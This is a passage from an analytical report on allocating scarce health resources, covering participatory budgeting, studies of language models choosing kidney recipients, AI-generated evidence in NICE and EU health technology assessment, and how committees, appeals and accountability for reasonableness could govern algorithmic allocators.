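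Suppose four residents have 8,000 francs and every project costs 2,000. Three of them support the same four projects, and the fourth supports only a choir. If the projects with the most votes win, the three residents get all four of theirs and the choir gets nothing. Under equal shares, each resident has 2,000 francs. The three can afford three of their projects, each paying about 667 francs per project, and the fourth pays for the choir.

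In Winterthur, the discussion groups also get virtual money, in an amount that depends on the weight of their aim. Each winning project has a receipt showing how much individuals and groups contributed. This partly meets Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition, although the receipt shows only who supported a project, not why. The residents also discussed real proposals, as an HTA committee does. A body that sets an annual budget could hold such discussions, but a transplant center with 45 minutes to answer a liver offer couldn't.

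### Language models as allocators

A hospital could skip the survey and ask a language model to choose the patient. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, kidney choices that people had faced in earlier studies, among them Freedman's eight patients. The models' choices mostly matched people's when one patient was better on every count, but often differed when there was a trade-off. People usually favored the younger patient but made exceptions, such as when that patient drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. In the most divisive cases, the models gave more weight than people did to expected years of life and less to time spent waiting.

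The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. In one set of 14 choices, 17 percent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 percent of the models'. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it regularly and the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option, for instance as "I need more information", made little difference. A doctor who sees the same confident recommendation every time can't tell from it that people disagree about the case, although an allocator does have to give one answer and consistency is useful.

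Some models gave different answers when the researchers changed how they presented the cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a different patient in 36 percent of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two descriptions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 43 percent when the questions came in a different order. Gemini 2.5 Pro never switched. Almost all the reversals involved patients with different numbers of dependents. These tests didn't vary the wording of the descriptions.

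Dickerson and colleagues then trained smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people. Training raised the best model's accuracy in predicting the same people's other decisions from 58 to 77 percent, about as good as a simple decision tree. When they trained the models on choices that included the coin, the models began to use it, but mostly when the person had made a definite choice.

In *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025) used real US transplant records and gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro three rules for deciding whether a kidney was compatible with a patient, based on height, weight and blood type. The models were right in 80 to 88 percent of cases, whereas a few lines of ordinary code would apply the rules correctly every time. Adding worked examples improved Claude's accuracy but reduced GPT-4o's from 88 to 75 percent.

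In another test, the models had to choose among 15 patients who were all compatible with the kidney. When the researchers left out height, weight and blood type, GPT-4o and Claude disproportionately chose women, and Gemini disproportionately chose men. The test included only 20 kidneys, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

All of these models are now well behind the best ones, and newer models should make fewer simple errors. Zilberstein and colleagues gave more recent models an easier task, predicting how the heart survey's participants would answer from their earlier choices and written explanations. For the 13 people who had written explanations, the fitted weights predicted 82 percent of the test answers. The best language model, GPT-6 Luna, predicted 73 percent alone and 79 percent when also given the fitted weights. The difference between 82 and 79 percent is only four answers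 out of 130, but there is no evidence here that the model learned anything useful from the explanations.

### Averaged choices or reasoned judgment

Freedman's participants took seven minutes on average to make 28 life-and-death choices, or about 15 seconds each. NICE's Citizens Council could spend up to three days on a topic. The extra time matters because people change their minds, as many did about severity in the NICE Listens workshops. An algorithm trained on their first answers would have kept applying a view they no longer held.

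Participants also can't change what they are asked. In the heart survey, for example, nobody could give weight to patients' quality of life because it wasn't one of the six outcomes. *What if I Don’t Like any of the Choices?*, a paper on algorithms that assign students to schools, argues that participation based on individual preferences may hold back distributive justice, and calls for forms of participation that let people express more.

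Daniels's objection to averaging people's moral views applies here. In the heart survey, the weight for hard-to-match patients averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Since no weight can be negative, a few participants probably gave these patients a lot of weight and many gave them almost none. A patient who asks why the weight is 0.10 can learn only that it is the average of 26 people's numbers, which is hardly a reason in Daniels and Sabin's sense. Averaging also hid disagreement in the food project, where the twelve recommendations often included no group's first choice. Seven participants asked to see those first choices.

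One reply is that committees have the same faults. Oregon's ranking depended on 11 commissioners, and 12 people voted on the US lung score. NICE committees have treated doubtful evidence of severity in different ways. When 412 Food Rescue's staff compared their models, they found that some staff favored mid-sized organizations and others large ones, although all were working toward the same mission. A fitted model at least applies the same weights every day. If the weights are public, critics can also test them, as federal officials did with the answers to Oregon's telephone survey.

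This reply is right about consistency, but the studies so far are no more representative than a committee. All but one of the food project's participants were white, and the researchers recruited none of the people who eat the donated food, relying instead on staff who serve them to speak for them. Thousands of people can answer 40 questions but can't hold a discussion, so a bigger survey could fix this more easily than a bigger committee could, though the survey would still not produce reasons.

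Fitted models may be more useful for informing a discussion than for replacing it. One staff member at 412 Food Rescue had assumed volunteers cared mainly about short drives. The volunteers' models showed that many cared just as much about need, and she began to question the weight she had given to travel time. She thought she had probably been hearing mostly from the volunteers who complained.

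## AI-produced evidence in health technology assessment

NICE's committees still decide by discussion, but AI now helps to produce some of the evidence that HTA bodies discuss. Companies and HTA bodies use it, or are testing it, for four main kinds of work:

- Screening: sorting through thousands of abstracts to find the relevant studies.
- Extraction: copying results out of published papers, or facts out of patient records.
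- Modeling: writing the code for an economic model, adapting a model to another country, or checking it for errors.
- Drafting: writing reports, submissions and plain-language summaries.

It is hard to say how common AI-produced evidence is in health technology assessment (HTA). As of October 2025, NICE had not knowingly received an economic model that a company had built with generative AI. But NICE believes companies are already using AI for several HTA tasks, according to *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, its plan for 2026/27. NICE also wants to halve the staff time spent on each piece of guidance by 2030, and plans to test AI for literature reviews if it gets copyright approval. *Artificial Intelligence Integration in Health Technology Assessments*, by Ting, Badin and colleagues, describes German guidance on screening with machine learning and a screening tool in Quebec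 based on GPT-4.

The professional society Health Technology Assessment international (HTAi) brought HTA bodies and companies together to discuss AI at its yearly forum, held in Portugal in January 2025 (HTAi, *Global Policy Forum*). The forum's report emphasized trust, human control, and safeguards proportionate to risk. Forum members then set up a group to continue the discussion. Its coordinators, named in HTAi's *Community of Practice on AI for HTA activities*, come from NICE, its Canadian and German counterparts, and two companies that submit evidence to such bodies, Sanofi and Bristol Myers Squibb.

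### How accurate are the tools?

Jagpreet Chhatwal and Rachael Fleurence responded to the forum's report by arguing that AI is most useful for specific, well-defined tasks, according to Harvard CHDS's *Gen-AI Use in HTA*. Their best evidence comes from Cao and colleagues, who compared an AI workflow with the usual method, in which two people review each study independently:

| | AI workflow | Human reviewers |
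|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies found | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant studies correctly excluded | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

If 100 of 10,000 abstracts were relevant, the AI would find about 97 of them and the human reviewers about 82. The AI and the reviewers would each also let through roughly 200 irrelevant abstracts. Missed studies can change a review's conclusion. One review had found no clear effect of special nutrition before surgery on how long patients stayed in the hospital. The AI workflow found five more eligible studies, and with those included, patients who received the nutrition went home about a day earlier.

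The tools did this well when people gave them explicit criteria and a fixed list of facts to extract. When Chhatwal and Fleurence wrote, attempts to automate a whole review, from the question to the conclusions, had produced mixed and often disappointing results. Chhatwal offers these cautions as an insider, having co-founded Value Analytics Labs, which builds AI tools for this kind of work.

Economic models are harder to test, because two competent economists can build different ones from the same brief. NICE's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025) reports three tests with specialist companies. In one, Estima Scientific gave a tool an outline and a spreadsheet of inputs for a model that NICE had already published. Using Claude Sonnet 3.7, the tool built the model in 24 minutes. A line-by-line check found three errors in 1,500 lines of code, but total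 costs and QALYs differed from the original by 37 percent. With the older Claude Sonnet 3.5, they differed by 23 percent. The conclusions about cost-effectiveness stayed the same.

Estima attributed most of the gap to different assumptions, not to coding mistakes. Today's language models are much better at programming, but they still have to pick an assumption wherever an economist's outline leaves something open, and somebody has to notice that they did.

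Value Analytics Labs ran the other two tests. It first rebuilt a US model of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab and got $360,000 per QALY, compared with $236,000 in the original. The company judged this good enough because its main aim was to adapt the model to the UK. Both figures are far too high for most HTA bodies to accept, so the gap probably wouldn't change a decision here, but the same proportional gap would turn £30,000 per QALY into about £46,000.

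The company's second tool ran a 14-item checklist on an asthma model that a NICE economist had already checked. Its results matched the economist's on 12 items, and one item didn't apply. On the last item, the tool correctly reported a failure. The economist had recorded a pass after forgetting to reset some quality weights to zero for that check. The checklist tests simple logic and arithmetic, so a model that contains a wrong number can still pass every item.

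### What companies have to disclose

NICE's *Use of AI in evidence generation* (2024) sets out what it expects from companies and external assessors. The EU's HTA Coordination Group adopted its own principles on 15 July 2026, according to Cytel's *The EU HTA AI Guidance Has Arrived* (2026). They cover the dossiers that companies prepare for joint clinical assessments, which are reviews of a treatment's clinical evidence on behalf of all member states. McCool, in *HTA Coordination Group issues guidance on AI use in Joint Clinical Assessment*, quotes the principles at length:

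| | NICE | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Declare any use of AI, explain the choice of method, and report what people did | Identify AI-generated or AI-informed outputs, name the tool and version, and keep the prompts in case assessors request them |
| Validation | Carry out technical and external validation, and present the results | Keep it possible to verify that the work follows existing guidance on methods |
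| Responsibility | The company or assessor is accountable for what it submits, and AI should not replace people | The company is responsible, and no step may be fully automated without a person answerable for its quality |

The EU doesn't require companies to disclose AI that only corrects spelling and grammar. But when a company uses AI to estimate how well one treatment works compared with another, NICE requires the company to vary its assumptions and check the result against other methods.

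Canada's Drug Agency (2025) adopted all of NICE's positions with minor changes. In July 2026 it added guidance on using AI to extract facts from unstructured health data, such as doctors' notes. Smart & Biggar, a Canadian law firm, reports that the agency does not yet want AI to replace established methods that give reliable results. The guidance also covers the potential impact of extraction errors, according to Becaris Publishing.

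Unlike the EU principles, NICE's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) best practice principles* (2025) cover the assessors' own use of AI. They make clear that an HTA body remains responsible for its decision whatever tools it used. They also recommend audit logs and suggest that, for now, companies submit a conventional model alongside an AI-assisted one, but the principles are only advisory.

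These rules all make someone responsible for errors, but they don't ensure that anyone finds them. A company has more reason to look for mistakes that make its drug seem worse than for ones that make it seem better.

### From misread letters to the cost per QALY

Suppose a drug for a chronic illness costs £4,500 a year and halves the number of hospital admissions. Each admission costs the NHS £3,000 and reduces the patient's QALYs by 0.1. The company's economic model covers ten years and, for simplicity, doesn't discount later years.

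The model needs an estimate of how often patients on current care are admitted to the hospital. An AI tool searches 10,000 letters written over a year about 1,000 patients and counts 1,500 admissions. The real number is 1,200. The tool counted 300 follow-up letters about old admissions as new admissions.

| | With the tool's count | With the real count |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions per patient per year | 1.5 | 1.2 |
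| Admissions prevented over ten years | 7.5 | 6 |
| Cost of drug minus hospital savings | £22,500 | £27,000 |
| QALYs gained | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Cost per QALY | £30,000 | £45,000 |

The drug appears to cost £30,000 per QALY, in the middle of NICE's current range of £25,000 to £35,000, but it actually costs £45,000. The input was 25 percent too high, which lowered the estimated cost per QALY by a third because the error inflated both the savings and the health gain.

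The company could truthfully report that its tool had handled 97 percent of the letters correctly, but the errors in the other 3 percent are all in the same direction, so they don't cancel out. The usual analysis of uncertainty wouldn't reveal this bias either. If admissions occur independently, 1,500 admissions among 1,000 patients give a 95 percent range of about 1.42 to 1.58 per patient a year, and the cost per QALY stays between roughly £27,000 and £33,400. The committee would see an estimate from real patient records with a reassuringly narrow range around it.

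By then, the input looks like settled evidence. Members can argue about whether the drug's effect will last, because that is clearly an assumption, but 1.5 admissions a year looks like a count. External assessors can rerun the economic model without consulting the confidential letters, which they may never see. A specialist might think the rate sounds high but attribute it to differences in patients between hospitals.

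People make this kind of mistake too, but two people who read the letters separately would probably disagree about some of the follow-ups and find the problem. A second run of the same tool would probably repeat it. An independent reviewer rereading a random sample would be a better safeguard. In 200 letters, the reviewer would expect to find about six mistakes, all of them adding an admission, and that pattern would matter much more than the tool's 97 percent accuracy.

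### A chance to object before the committee meets

Aziz, Sadique and colleagues, in *Pre-Deliberative Contestability for AI in Health Technology Assessment* (2026), looked for rules that would let someone challenge such a number. They searched the literature and policy documents from January 2018 to March 2026 and selected 29 governance instruments. Most were general AI frameworks, health-sector frameworks or HTA guidance, and three came from neighboring fields such as privacy law. For each instrument, they rated seven dimensions of good governance, including contestability, as absent, stated as a principle, or specific enough to put into practice.

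No instrument covered all seven standards. Contestability was the only one without a workable procedure in any instrument on AI in HTA, appearing only as a principle. Such procedures exist in privacy law, in rules on automated government decisions, and in HTA for ordinary evidence, where NICE has comment periods and appeals. Aziz and colleagues consider the lack of a procedure for AI in HTA the most important gap, because people outside an agency need a way to challenge it before they can verify that it meets the other six standards.

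They propose a stage during assessment at which people could challenge AI-derived inputs before the committee meets, with requirements that depend on the risk. This stage is part of a framework based on accountability for reasonableness. They call the framework preliminary, and nobody has tested it yet. In the admissions example, a challenger might ask for the sample of 200 letters, and the committee would then start from £45,000 per QALY, or at least know that the £30,000 figure was disputed.

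The timing makes sense because a number is easier to correct before a committee has built its reasoning on it. Committees can still make corrections later, as the exa-cel committee did when it changed its count of crises after reading comments on its draft.

Whether AI needs a separate stage is less clear. External assessors already examine a company's evidence before the first NICE meeting, which is how they found the model with four deaths per patient. In the admissions case, they would lack access to the letters, and another deadline wouldn't provide it. The prompts that the EU tells companies to keep wouldn't replace the letters, since a sensible prompt can still produce 300 miscounted admissions. A new stage could also favor whoever can afford to use it. A drug company would pay experts to challenge an AI-derived number that hurt its product, but patients who stand to lose other care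 have nobody to do the same for them.

### Can software reproduce NICE's decisions?

AI could also imitate the appraisal itself. Holmes, a consultant at the University of York, tried this in *Can MCDA Informed AI Improve Consistency in HTA Decisions* (2026) using 1000minds, a program for multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA). MCDA scores options on several factors and combines the scores using weights. Holmes weighted clinical effectiveness, uncertainty, sustainability, equity and health need. The program combined these with cost-effectiveness figures from published committee papers and made a recommendation for each product.

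Its recommendations were generally consistent with NICE's, though Holmes gives no percentage. Where they differed, the public documents didn't make clear why. Changing the weights had little effect on the level of agreement. Holmes takes this as a sign that committees don't value the other factors consistently, and argues for transparent weights that the public helps choose.

A simpler explanation for why the weights didn't matter is that cost-effectiveness decided most of the cases. Dakin and colleagues could predict 82 percent of NICE's earlier decisions from the cost per QALY alone. If cost per QALY determines nearly all the decisions, an imitation of the committee will agree with it almost regardless of the other weights, and the test can't show whether members treat equity consistently.

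High agreement would also be less impressive than it sounds, because NICE has been recommending about 91 percent of the medicines it evaluates. A program that recommended every medicine would agree with NICE 91 percent of the time. One that matched 90 of every 91 approvals but only three of every nine refusals would agree 93 percent of the time, while still approving two-thirds of the medicines the committee rejected.

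The program also does not have to choose the assumptions, because the cost per QALY in the committee papers already reflects the committee's choice. A harder test would give the program the raw submissions and the experts' objections before the meeting and have it choose the assumptions itself.

Even perfect agreement would show only that the software decides as NICE does. If Naci and colleagues are right that the drugs NICE approved from 2000 to 2020 caused a net loss of population health, software that matched NICE perfectly would have approved them too. The software might have a more modest use in flagging decisions that seem inconsistent with earlier ones, so that the committee has to explain them.

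### Whether to use AI more

The most obvious attraction of AI-produced evidence is speed. Cao and colleagues reproduced and updated a whole issue of Cochrane reviews in two days. But much of the delay in an appraisal has other causes. The exa-cel committee met three times in eight months because people disagreed about the evidence and the price was too high, and a model built in 24 minutes would not have resolved either problem.

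Faster modeling might do more to improve quality. Nobody showed the exa-cel committee what would happen if the treatment's effect faded. With AI, external assessors could model that scenario and dozens of others in an afternoon, or build a rival model from scratch to see whether it produced the same result. Software can also run the same checks on every submission, which people don't always do when they are tired, but a flaw in the software would affect every submission.

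The gain could be larger for poorer countries. An agency with only a few economists can't build many models, but with AI it could adapt models from elsewhere and keep its literature reviews up to date. In NICE's test with the Alzheimer's model, the tool found UK data and updated the code, but experts still had to decide which inputs needed changing. A small agency might not have those experts, and some countries don't have the local data. If a few companies own the best tools, such an agency could also come to depend on a vendor whose work it can't check.

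Chhatwal and Fleurence warn that responsibility can get lost when reviewers rely on a tool and the agency relies on the tool's vendor. They think HTA agencies have been right to move slowly, partly because it is often unclear whether agencies may legally upload confidential prices and unpublished trial data to an outside company's system. They worry more about each agency using AI in its own way, with no shared benchmarks. Participants in NICE's workshops were concerned that if junior economists stop building models, which is how they learn, there may be fewer people in the long term who can spot a bad one.

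Patient representatives who responded to the forum asked which humans stay in the loop. An analyst who approves an AI summary of patients' comments counts as human oversight, but the patients may not recognize their comments in the summary. Summarizing comments may be riskier than it looks. A summary of the exa-cel comments might have accurately reported that patients described stigma in hospitals but omitted that many stay at home during a crisis, the detail that changed the committee's count. NICE's best practice principles suggest exploring AI in live committee meetings to speed up decisions, which would leave even less time to notice such an omission.

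NICE plans to finish a best-practice framework by March 2027 and to keep revising it as AI changes. It has also suggested a mock appraisal, in which people critique an AI-assisted submission or AI helps to critique an ordinary one. Planting a few errors in the mock submission, such as an inflated count of hospital admissions, would show whether anyone catches them before the committee votes.

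## Which committee procedures could govern an AI allocator

NICE recommends around 70 medicines a year, and exa-cel took three committee meetings. At around 70 cases a year, a committee would need about a thousand years to discuss the more than 71,000 VI-SPDAT assessments that housing staff in Los Angeles completed between 2015 and 2018.

The comparison is a little unfair, because NICE doesn't decide about individuals either. Its recommendation on exa-cel covers everyone who meets the criteria, so it is effectively a rule. The equivalent decision for an AI allocator is choosing a weight, a time horizon or an eligibility test, which a committee has time to discuss. Even at 70 decisions a year, discussion takes a lot of resources. Oortwijn and colleagues cite a report that NICE judged its spending of resources on discussing individual topics to be inefficient and unsustainable.

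### What an hour of discussion buys

According to Oortwijn and colleagues, deliberation is most useful when people are likely to disagree about which facts are relevant, how to interpret them, or which values should count.

Suppose a regional health service has 100 places a year on a rehabilitation program and 1,000 eligible applicants. Software predicts how many QALYs each applicant would gain and ranks them. The predictions are imprecise: 60 people are clearly above the cutoff, 860 are clearly below it, and 80 are too close to separate, with 40 places left for them. A committee of 12 costs £50 per member per hour. If the same money could buy a QALY for £13,000 elsewhere in the health service, discussion has to improve the average result by at least this much to pay for itself:

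| Use of the committee | Hours | Cost | Places affected | Extra time in full health needed per place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss all 1,000 applicants for half an hour each | 500 | £300,000 | 100 | 84 days |
| Discuss only the 80 close cases | 40 | £24,000 | 40 | 17 days |
| Debate the weights, then keep them for three years | 40 | £24,000 | 300 | 2 days |

The figures depend on invented prices, but discussing rules will nearly always affect more people per hour than discussing cases. The table also leaves out whatever applicants gain from feeling that someone listened to them. For the 80 close cases, the alternative to a panel is a lottery, which costs almost nothing, so the panel would have to choose noticeably better than chance to justify its expense.

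The service could divide its choices like this:

| Choice | Method | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by need or by benefit | Deliberation | People disagree about values, and the answer affects everyone |
| Number of future years to count | Deliberation | It can reverse the order of younger and older applicants |
| Each applicant's expected benefit | Calculation | Later records can show how accurate the predictions were |
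| Extra weight for severe illness | Deliberation | Members can compare who would get places under different weights |
| Order of the 1,000 applicants | Calculation | The committee has already made the value choices |
| Last 40 places among 80 close cases | Calculation, by lottery | The model can't tell these applicants apart |
| A test result that a clerk entered wrongly | Appeal | The applicant or their doctor is likeliest to notice |
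| A relevant fact that the model doesn't use | Appeal | Someone has to judge how much it matters |
| Low scores for a whole age group | Deliberation | The rule itself may be wrong |

Some individual cases merit a panel. The UK's National Appeals Panel, for example, hears cases of liver patients who don't fit the standard criteria. A case may also merit a panel if the decision will apply to later applicants, since the panel is then partly making a rule.

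### Technical checks and a standard method

NICE's practice of having an outside group check a company's economic model should transfer well to an AI allocator. The group would need the code, the records used to fit the model, and a fixed version to test. A vendor may refuse to share the code or records, and a system that retrains itself every week would change during testing. A public body could require all three in the contract.

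The assessors also need a standard to judge the model against. NICE's manual fixes the discount rate and the preferred questionnaire, so a company can't choose the ones that make its drug look best. A standard method for allocators could fix the prediction target, the time horizon and how missing data are handled. Where several choices are defensible, as with the baseline years for the UK liver score, the method could require results for each, so that the committee sees how much the choice changes the results before it approves a score.

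A housing agency has no common unit like the QALY, so its standard method would have to report several outcomes separately for the committee to weigh.

### Who sits on the committee and what they see

*Designing and Implementing Deliberative Processes for Health Technology Assessment* (Oortwijn et al.) provides a checklist with six phases: deciding whether to deliberate, preparing, conducting the discussion, supporting it, reporting the results, and evaluating the process. An organization uses the checklist to find missing features, not to score its process. Most of the questions suit an AI allocator, but the checklist was written for health technology assessment bodies, so it doesn't cover who may change the software or when to switch it off.

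Committee members can speak for themselves, act as delegates who report a group's views, or act as trustees who represent a group but use their own judgment. The rehabilitation program will turn away 900 people a year, and they have no association to represent them. A committee of clinicians and former participants would know very little about being refused, so it should include at least a few people who have applied without success.

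Committee size is less important. Some researchers suggest 10 to 15 members, but the standing committees of HTA bodies range from 9 in the Netherlands to 29 in France. Members also need pay and training, or only people with spare time and strong motivation will take part. According to one analysis of patient representation in Canada, too little may have been done to stop some patient voices from dominating the process.

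Oortwijn and colleagues suggest giving everyone the complete evidence, including the original economic model, rather than only an interpreted summary. Lay members and most clinicians can't read the inner workings of a machine learning model, but they can read a simulation of who would get a place under each set of weights, as the US lung committee did. Such a simulation may even make an allocator easier to discuss than a drug appraisal. Its builders decide which results it shows, however, so members need the right to ask for others, such as results by disability or distance from the clinic.

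The task force also suggests stopping members from introducing new information during a discussion, because the others have had no chance to examine it. A strict version of this rule would silence the nurse who says half her patients stop taking a drug because of nausea. A better rule for an allocator would be to adjourn so that analysts could check her claim against the records, rerun the simulation, and bring the results to the next meeting.

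The committee then has to settle on a number. Health technology assessment (HTA) bodies use consensus, voting or both. Suppose five members want to give distance weights of 5, 8, 10, 12 and 20 percent. The average is 11. If the last member exaggerates and asks for 40, the average rises to 15, but the median, the middle answer, stays at 10. For a single weight, using the median removes most of the reward for exaggerating. This method gets more complicated with several weights that must add up to 100 percent, so members might do better to vote on a few complete sets of weights.

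### Reasons that a person can check

A refused applicant could ask why the rule gives severity a certain weight, which is a question for the committee, or why the rule put them in 140th place, which is a question about the software. In its written guidance, NICE mostly answers the first kind of question, since it doesn't rank patients.

For a simple weighted sum, arithmetic gives the second answer. The service can tell the applicant that they scored 61 points, that the cutoff was 64, and that a higher score for severity would have made up the difference. A neural network may have no such breakdown. An analyst can approximate one, but the approximation may be wrong for this applicant. A language model can write fluent reasons for any ranking, but they may be unrelated to how it produced the ranking.

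The reason given for an applicant's rank is fairly easy to test. If the reason is mild symptoms, someone can change the symptoms in the record to severe, leave everything else alone, and run the model again. If the rank hardly moves, the explanation was false or at least incomplete. A service could let applicants run this test themselves with a public calculator, like the one patient groups want for the liver score. A model that often fails the test is a poor choice for allocating places, even if it predicts slightly better than a simple score.

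Publishing the weights also makes the allocator easier to game, as the use of balloon pumps in heart patients suggests. Keeping the weights secret would hide them from applicants more than from hospitals, which can work out a good deal from experience. It seems better to publish the weights and choose inputs that are hard to manipulate.

### Exceptions and appeals

The checklist asks five questions about an appeal process. The rehabilitation program might answer them as follows:

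| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What are the grounds? | A wrong record, an important fact that the model leaves out, or a breach of the published rules |
| Who hears the appeal? | Five people who neither designed the score nor set its weights |
| Who can appeal? | Any refused applicant, or someone acting for them |
| How does the panel decide? | By majority vote, with written reasons |
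| How long does it take? | Ten working days, with five places held open until then |

An appeal is of little use if every place has been filled by the time the panel meets. But holding back five places means that the people ranked 96th to 100th may lose theirs. If 45 people appeal and eight win, three of the winners still won't have a place. The service would have to hold back more places, promise these three a place next year, or admit that a successful appeal doesn't guarantee one.

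Appeals also favor people with time, confidence and a helpful doctor. To reduce this effect, the service could check a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed.

Because individual appeals can't fix an unfair rule, patient groups need a separate way to challenge a weight or a time horizon and make the committee reconsider it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) examines what people and organizations told the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics framework. Respondents disagreed about what contestability involves, but saw it as a protection for individuals and as similar to contesting a human decision. That comparison fits a wrong test result better than a flawed score, because one official's bad habits affect that official's cases, while a flaw in the software affects everyone's. The proposed stage for challenging AI-derived evidence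 before a health technology assessment (HTA) committee meets is closer to what a group would need.

### Reviewing the rules on schedule

Oortwijn and colleagues recommend reviewing a committee's terms of reference every three to five years. For an AI allocator, that interval is too long unless someone also monitors the results between reviews. The UK liver score, for example, ran for seven years before a formal review considered its effect on younger patients.

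The service could monitor each group's share of places and decide in advance what result would make the committee meet. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants are under 40. If places were assigned at random, this group would get 20 on average, and between 13 and 27 about 95 percent of the time. A trigger of 15 places would cause many false alarms, while a trigger of 12 would cause few but might miss a moderate problem for a year or two. Combining several years of results makes the test more sensitive. The trigger should lead to a discussion rather than an automatic correction, because younger applicants may have milder illness.

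The checklist also covers whether the organization described the change it wanted before it started, with a preference for an outside evaluator. This would have helped the OPTN when it changed the lung weights, because the board and its critics still have no agreed figures for judging the result.

### Does deliberation lead to better decisions?

Evidence on deliberative processes for health technology assessment (HTA) is thin. Oortwijn and colleagues note that these processes are rarely seen in full operation, and caution against assuming that they improve decisions everywhere. Most of the measures they suggest, such as trust, a sense of ownership and acceptance of the decision, depend on how people say they feel about the process. A committee could do well on all of these and still fund the wrong treatments, although Oortwijn and colleagues do suggest that HTA bodies might also look at health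 and its distribution.

The best evidence comes from individual cases. Oregon's commissioners produced a list that matched published cost-effectiveness better than their formula's list had, and patients' comments led to a correction in the count of crises in the exa-cel appraisal. Neither case was a controlled test. The commissioners' list differed from the formula's in much besides method, and nobody knows what the exa-cel committee would have decided without a meeting.

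An allocator allows better tests of committee deliberation. Members could write down their preferred weights before and after the discussion, and software could simulate both sets to show whether the discussion led to fewer deaths or wider gaps between groups. If the discussion changed which outcomes members wanted, though, the simulation couldn't show whether the old or new aims were better. A service could also give two committees the same evidence and compare their weights. If one gave distance a weight of 5 percent and the other 20 percent, applicants would have good reason to doubt both numbers.

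### Do people correct the software or defer to it?

Many public bodies plan to have a person check each recommendation, but whether this works seems to depend on what the person knows. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child maltreatment hotline where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's account, which gave them something to compare the score with.

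In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited people online to predict defendants' behavior with the help of a risk score. The participants' predictions were less accurate than the score alone. They couldn't judge how accurate the score was, and seeing it raised their risk estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for White defendants.

People may defer to software no more than to human experts. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Civil servants in the last experiment didn't show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over a discriminatory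 algorithm in the childcare benefits system had made them more careful.

None of these studies involved organs or housing, but they suggest that a reviewer needs independent information and enough time to use it. A clerk who sees only a name and a score has no basis for disagreeing. An agency that bought software to save on staff, however, may not want to pay for careful reviewers. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, observes that the promise of efficient, cheap or "neutral" decisions led public bodies to adopt these systems.

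Overriding the software can also do harm, as the out-of-sequence organ offers in the United States suggest. So staff should give a written reason for each override, and someone should check whether certain staff or kinds of applicants account for too many overrides.

### Accountability for reasonableness, applied to algorithms

Several writers have proposed holding algorithms to standards of this kind. *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) applies Daniels and Sabin's framework to AI that allocates medical resources, and argues that accuracy isn't enough because fair procedure requires explainable systems. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) discusses the justification that people who use automated systems to make decisions owe to those affected. It draws on the democratic ideal of public reason to ask what principles that justification should appeal to. Roughly, public reason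 requires grounds that citizens with different moral outlooks could all accept.

The most thorough criticism of the framework comes from health care. Badano (2017), in *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism*, argues that the relevance condition excludes too little, because almost any consideration has some relevance to getting value for money from a health budget. NICE's list of considerations had grown to include severity, innovation, disadvantage, children, the end of life and the views of stakeholders, and the framework had no rule for ranking them. It also allowed a body to put cost-effectiveness first in most conflicts, which Badano considers seriously unfair to individuals who lose a great deal so that each member of a large group can gain a little.

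Badano would replace relevance with a stricter test that requires decision-makers to choose the arrangement most acceptable to the person who finds it least acceptable. They compare people's claims in pairs instead of adding them up. If a program can give 1,000 people 1 QALY each or 50 people 20 each, the 50 take priority, because each of them has more to lose than any one of the 1,000. In an earlier thesis, *Deliberative Democracy, Public Reason and the Allocation of Clinical Care Resources* (2014), Badano concludes that only four of the commonly proposed values pass a test of this kind: priority for the worst off, ability to benefit, the special importance of clinical care, and cost.

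This would give an AI allocator much clearer instructions and rule out some existing ones. Living near a donor hospital doesn't give a patient a stronger claim to a lung, so distance could count only as far as it affects cost or how well the lung works. But comparing claims in pairs gives the same answer even if the larger group has 100,000 people, in which case the program would lose 100,000 QALYs to gain 1,000. Badano discusses a possible solution, defended by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, which allows smaller claims to be added up when each is strong enough to remain relevant next to the larger ones. The stricter test shortens the list of reasons, but a committee would still have to decide how strong a smaller claim must be to count.

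Badano's other main objection is that powerful groups can steer a committee without anyone noticing. When members balance conflicting values by intuition, they can't fully explain the result, so pressure from a lobby can pass for moral judgment. In 2005, British newspapers and patient groups campaigned for the use of the drug Herceptin in early-stage breast cancer before regulators had assessed its safety for that use or NICE had appraised it. The health secretary met staff from a local health body that had refused to pay for it, and the body then reversed its decision.

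Badano accepts that published reasons and appeals help, since no official would openly say they funded a drug to please its manufacturer. An allocator may help a little more, because a committee that raises a weight from 10 to 15 percent has to put the new number into the software, and anyone with the data can then calculate who gains and who loses. But a lobby that would have had to win dozens of separate decisions now needs to change only one number, and it may find a time horizon or a baseline year that hardly anyone is watching. Publishing every change to the software, with its simulated effects, would make this harder.

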